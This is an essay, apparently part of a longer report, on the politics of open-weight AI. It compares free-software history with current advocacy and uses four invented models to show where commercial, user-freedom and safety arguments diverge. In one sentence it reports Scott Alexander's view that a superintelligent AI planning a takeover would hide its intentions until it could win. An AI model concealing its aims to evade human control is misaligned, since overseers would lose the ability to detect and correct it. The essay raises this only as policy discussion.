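The FSF's ethics never gave it a reason to keep a useful program from the public, so people who want to restrict some releases are in a different position from Stallman's. He feared that people would hear the practical reasons for free software and never learn the ethical one, whereas someone who wants to hold back a dangerous model has to worry that people will hear the ethical reason and take it for a closed company's sales pitch.

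Kelkar (2026), in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot from the history*, is one of the few writers to draw the parallel with free software directly. He argues that sharing source code was always a means, which different people used for different ends. The free software movement set out to free computer users, and in his view open source freed developers instead. Supporters of open weights also share a means, and Kelkar thinks they will have to reconcile their ends. They can put this off as long as those ends lead to the same decisions.

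### Four invented models

Suppose a company that rents out computing power has trained four models and has to decide which to publish.

- **The translator** works with rare languages. Publishing it would bring in customers who pay the company to run it, and it is hard to misuse.
- **The bug finder** finds flaws in software and can exploit them. Publishing it would bring in even more customers, but anyone could use it to attack a hospital.
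- **The note-taker** writes up medical appointments. The company earns a lot by selling access and would lose that income if it published the weights. Misuse would do little harm to other people.
- **The virologist** helps laboratories design vaccines and could help somebody make a pathogen. Laboratories pay well for access.

| Model | Profitable to publish? | Risk to others | Commercial argument | User-freedom argument | Safety argument |
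|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | Yes | Low | Publish | Publish | Publish |
| Bug finder | Yes | High | Publish | Publish | Hold back |
| Note-taker | No | Low | Keep closed | Publish | Publish |
| Virologist | No | High | Keep closed | Publish | Hold back |

The table simplifies two things. Stallman would also let the company keep any of these models for private use, but he would object if it sold access while withholding the weights. The safety column depends on the assumption that the bug finder would help attackers more than defenders, which many signatories of the open-weights letter would dispute.

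Any two of the three arguments lead to the same conclusion about exactly two models, but all three do so only for the translator. People can therefore sign a statement that open models are good for business, freedom and safety, and campaign together without noticing any disagreement as long as every new model resembles the translator. When the first bug finder appeared, those who had joined for business or freedom would want it published, and those who had joined for safety would not.

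A closed-model company can hide a different conflict by saying that keeping weights private is good for both business and safety. That is true in the virologist example, but in the note-taker example the company's only reason is income, and a general statement about safety makes that reason sound better than it is.

How much this matters depends on how many models of each kind there are. When open models were weak, nearly all of them were like the translator, so a combined message did safety advocates little harm. As open models get better at hacking and biology, more of them will be like the bug finder.

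Few safety researchers or supporters of open models have written about whether to keep these arguments apart. Most discuss whether to publish weights, so readers have to infer their views on how to campaign from remarks made in passing. The rest of this section covers four possible answers.

### Separate the arguments and the campaigns

Someone who took Stallman's advice literally would make the ethical case alone and stay out of campaigns that companies lead. Supporters of openness have ethical reasons that don't depend on Nvidia. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, for instance, thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. A campaign based on that argument could continue if Nvidia lost interest, and could criticise Nvidia if the company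 became too powerful.

People who want restrictions have even more to gain from keeping their distance from companies. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (Ngo, 2024), Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, argued that outsiders find it hard to know how far to trust stated motives, so they look at who would gain power. He listed preventing the release of model weights as one thing safety advocates do that looks like seeking power, and an accelerationist movement focused on open-source AI as one of the reactions. It is easier to suspect a safety group of seeking power when it campaigns alongside a company that sells closed models.

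One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Sometimes people say releasing model weights is bad* complained of a generic "yay open-source" mood that could make it harder to stop releasing weights later. This is close to Stallman's worry about the word "open". The commenter offered no evidence that the mood has this effect, and the experiments on moral and practical language described earlier don't test it.

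But Ngo's argument also counts against separate campaigns. He says people react to the likely balance of power "regardless of stated motivations". If a safety group proposes a rule that would leave the strongest models with three companies, it will meet the same resistance whether or not it campaigns with one of them. To reduce that resistance, it would have to change the proposal, for example by giving outsiders some power over the three companies. Ngo recommends informing the public and finding ways to stop power from becoming too concentrated.

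A later reviewer of Ngo's post scored it zero, arguing that American politics polarises any issue that becomes prominent and will keep doing so without electoral reform. If the reviewer is right, careful advocates would avoid less of the hostility than Ngo hoped.

Separate campaigns also have fewer allies. If EleutherAI had refused to sign anything that Nvidia had signed, its researchers would have kept their reasons separate from Nvidia's, but policymakers would have heard less from people who study how to make open models safer.

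### Combine them to win allies

The usual argument for a combined message is that officials worry about different things, such as prices, China or hackers, and a letter that covers all three has something for each official. Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, writes that Mozilla signed the open-weights letter although it is very different from many of the other signatories and doesn't always agree with them. Mozilla believed in the letter's "spirit and substance", particularly the claim that openness may be one of the most important paths to safety.

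Mozilla could reasonably think this was worth it. By September it could write in its report that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. The letter may not have caused that, since even Amodei opposed a ban, but a coalition that includes Google and Microsoft is harder to ignore than a few non-profits.

Messages that combine ethical and commercial arguments tend to be vaguest about the models that are hardest to judge. In June 2026 Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, published an op-ed with Kevin Xu, *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*. They presented open source as good for education, competition and innovation, traced it back to the free software movement, and wrote that it "is safe, secure, and drives economic growth". Further down, they granted that open models near the frontier might have security implications worth monitoring, but a general reader would probably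 remember the earlier claim that open source is safe.

Four months later, Lambert gave a guest lecture to a Harvard class on AI safety. His slides, *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), contrast free software with open source and list capitalism, scientific progress, preventing concentrated power, and freedom as separate reasons people want open models. He put himself in the scientific group and added that building open models had been a distinctive career path for someone who wasn't an AI insider.

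The students learned who supports open models for which reason, which the op-ed's readers could not. They could work out that an investor and a scientist might disagree about a bug finder. "A case that hides its weak points is an advertisement," from the introduction to Mozilla's report, is a good standard for this.

A safety advocate who joins a combined campaign also takes a risk that a chip maker doesn't. If the advocate later opposes a particular release, other members can quote the shared statement in reply. The advocate can reduce this risk by saying, when signing, which models the statement should not cover.

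### State the reasons separately and cooperate on measures

People can support the same rule for openly different reasons, as free software and open source developers did for years while writing programs together. In AI, antirez thinks open weights are the mildest risk and Amodei thinks they may be riskier than closed models, yet both want someone other than the developer to judge whether a strong model is safe. Amodei asks for mandatory tests, while antirez asks for a joint safety organisation that includes experts from around the world and is recognised by the governments of the countries where the leading companies are based.

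Both sides could also accept the waiting period proposed on the Effective Altruism Forum. The writer wanted a fixed length because bureaucracy and special interests could delay an open-ended review indefinitely. For the bug finder, the company might offer defenders access through a service, then publish the weights six months later. Users would get the weights, defenders would have time to repair their systems, and the company would lose half a year of extra business.

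Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, consider it legitimate to fear both unsafe models and control of AI by a few companies. In their view, the companies now decide who may examine their models, when, and how much of the result becomes public. They propose new, well-funded public-interest institutes that do their own advanced research and can advise governments. They compare this to medicine, where a company develops a vaccine but does not approve it alone. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, similarly calls for a research commons with enough computing power to work at the frontier.

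| Measure | Why someone who favours openness might accept it | Why someone worried about misuse might accept it | Who might still object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tests for the strongest open and closed models | Companies no longer judge their own models, and a blanket ban looks less necessary | Testers can find dangers before release | Developers who lose time, or whose models fail |
| A fixed waiting period before publication | The weights do come out | Defenders can prepare | The FSF, and people worried about biology |
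| Independent institutes with access to closed models | Knowledge spreads beyond the companies | More people can check safety claims | Companies that want to protect their methods |

The main weakness is that agreement on a measure can hide a conflict, just as a combined slogan can. Everyone may welcome tests while the translator and the note-taker pass them. When the bug finder fails, somebody has to decide whether the company may publish it, and supporters who never discussed that will find they wanted different things. The tiers Özcan and colleagues propose would settle this beforehand, but only for people who accept that danger can justify withholding weights. Someone who thinks users are always entitled to a model they depend on would reject the measure itself.

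Measures that all the negotiating parties support can also fail people who had no say in them. Scott (2026) discusses the open-weights letter and the "Pacing the Frontier" petition together in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*. He argues that the letter would embed AI throughout the economy, while the petition could make the few frontier companies indispensable for defining the dangers and writing the rules. People who want less AI in their schools and workplaces would get nothing from a compromise between the two. The institutes that Asawa and Gonzalez propose would partly answer this objection if the companies didn't choose the staff, but independent experts may still not share the public's priorities.

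### Stay neutral

The fullest case for neutrality is in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten by the blogger Scott Alexander, who says he is worried about superintelligent AI himself. He thinks most AI safety organisations have been "quietly neutral" about open weights, and knows of none that has made opposing them central to its work. Some have proposed policies that open weights might not survive, but they treat this as collateral damage.

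The Center for AI Safety's newsletter partly supports him. Its account of the open-weights letter warned about misuse but did not call for a ban. However, the center's political arm had sponsored SB 1047 two years earlier, so the organisation has sometimes taken part in the argument.

Alexander values open weights because they are the only way an AI can truly be its user's property, and he thinks they could determine whether people become "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". The FSF values openness for nearly the same reason. He doubts that open weights can last, but would rather wait for that to become clear than campaign against them.

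He argues that people would much rather react to disasters than prepare for them, so asking for precautions in advance uses up a great deal of goodwill and often fails. Advocates should therefore save their effort for dangers where it would be too late to act after the first disaster. He thinks people must prepare in advance for a superintelligent AI that plans to take over, because it would hide its intentions until it could win. With hacking, he expects some billions of dollars in damage, followed by panic and a ban.

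He makes the same argument about biological weapons, with more hesitation. Most terrorist attempts to use them have been incompetent, and the median number of deaths in Wikipedia's list of such attacks is zero. AI will make these attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so an anthrax mailing that would have killed one person would kill two. He expects governments to "ban everything" in response.

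Alexander gives the best counterargument himself. Attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one in the short time between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. Some invented numbers show how much depends on this. If noticeable attempts happen at random at an average rate of $r$ a year, the chance of at least one in $t$ years is

$$1 - e^{-rt}$$

Suppose there is one attempt every two years on average, and AI takes one year to go from doubling the danger to multiplying it by a thousand. The chance of a warning in that year is $1 - e^{-0.5} \approx 0.39$, so there would probably be none. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent as well as more deadly. With two a year, the chance of a warning would rise to $1 - e^{-2} \approx 0.86$. His neutrality depends on something like the second figure, which still leaves a one-in-seven chance of no warning.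 He also thinks hacking alone might alarm people enough.

The warning might not produce the reaction Alexander expects. By early December 2026, the reported use of a DeepSeek model to attack South Korean banks had not led the American government to ban Chinese weights, though a worse attack in the United States might. But a ban after a disaster would stop only future releases. Alexander's plan is safe only if the models already published when the first disaster happens are not much more dangerous than the one that caused it.

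*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an essay from July 2026, argues that people who believe AI threatens humanity's survival should stop using the public's attention for unrelated subjects such as housing. When applied to open weights, this argument is much stronger for people who mainly fear losing control of AI than for people who mainly fear misuse. Someone who thinks the danger will come from a closed laboratory's best model could leave open weights alone. For someone who thinks it will come from a terrorist who downloads a model with a virologist's expertise, open weights are the main issue.

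Safety advocates can also stay neutral about policy and still give their reasons. Stallman objects to neutral terms for free software because people who want to stand up for freedom have to show that they support it. Alexander would accept something like this, since he wants safety advocates to give their honest prediction and then take no action. He adds that if they support a policy that would incidentally damage open weights, they should admit the damage.

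The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, could test that rule. According to the Center for AI Safety, it would require developers to be able to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" the systems it covers. Those might include downloaded copies, a problem that SB 1047 also had at first. If they do, the bill's supporters could honestly say that they want a way to stop a dangerous system and that this would mean developers could no longer publish the most capable weights.

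### Which interests advocates should declare

The four invented models also give a way to check a closed-model company's safety proposals. Safety is a reason to hold back the bug finder and the virologist, but a company that sells closed models would also prefer that nobody publish a good note-taker. If the company is really concerned about safety, it should accept open competitors like the note-taker even though they take away its customers.

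Amodei's statement for Anthropic does fairly well on this test. He went against the company's commercial interest by praising harmless open models and acknowledging that the ban he opposed would protect American AI companies from competition. He also asked for chip controls and action against distillation, but these would help Anthropic's sales as well as serve his stated aims, so his support for them reveals less about his motives.

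In late September, Anthropic released a report arguing, according to *Media Monitor*, that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 poses a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone can download and modify it. GLM-5.3 may well be able to find software bugs, but it also competes with Anthropic's models. Anthropic would therefore have had a reason to publish the report whether or not the risk was real, so readers have to judge it by its evidence, preferably with help from testers who don't sell models.

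The Next Web tested Anthropic's consistency. In June 2026, when export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw its strongest models, the company called the order disproportionate and argued that the same capability was widely available from other models. The letter's signatories said much the same about open weights in July. The comparison is fair up to a point, since both objected to restricting one kind of capable model while others stayed available. But the rival Anthropic named, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, was a closed model whose developer could still monitor its users. Anthropic can consistently say that withdrawing a monitored model gains little when other monitored models remain, and that publishing an unmonitored one adds a new risk.

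The timing of safety arguments against open models is weaker evidence of a commercial motive than it looks. Krikorian observes that the loudest of these arguments arrived around when open models became cheap enough to compete. But he also dates Amodei's warning to Congress about open-source AI to 2023, when open models were a much smaller threat to sales. Competition may explain why companies now argue this more loudly, but not where Amodei got the argument.

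Everyone else in the debate has interests too. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, is sceptical of the high-minded language of the companies that opposed a ban. Michele Catasta, an executive at Replit, which builds its products on other companies' models, told her plainly that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure", which everyone in the business would welcome.

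It would help if advocates said what they or their employers stand to gain, and named a decision in which their reasons would go against their own interests. Nvidia could say whether it would support tests that delayed a popular open model. A safety organisation could name its funders and describe an open model it would be glad to see published. Supporters of openness often complain that they can't tell which models safety advocates would ever allow, and answering that complaint would be more useful than a general assurance of goodwill.

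Artzi shows how the first half of the rule can work. He discloses that he works for Google DeepMind, and says he is writing only as a Cornell professor and has deliberately left Google out. He also admits that academics support open models partly because their research, including his own, depends on them. The disclosure makes the essay easier to trust, although readers don't get his opinion of one of the largest companies involved.

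Asawa and Gonzalez doubt that a company can ever fully separate its safety arguments from its interests, and conclude that independent institutions should do more of the judging. They also have an interest in this conclusion, since their plan would send money and computing power to researchers like them, who stayed in academia while colleagues left for better-funded companies. They are open enough about this for readers to take it into account, and the plan may still be a good one.
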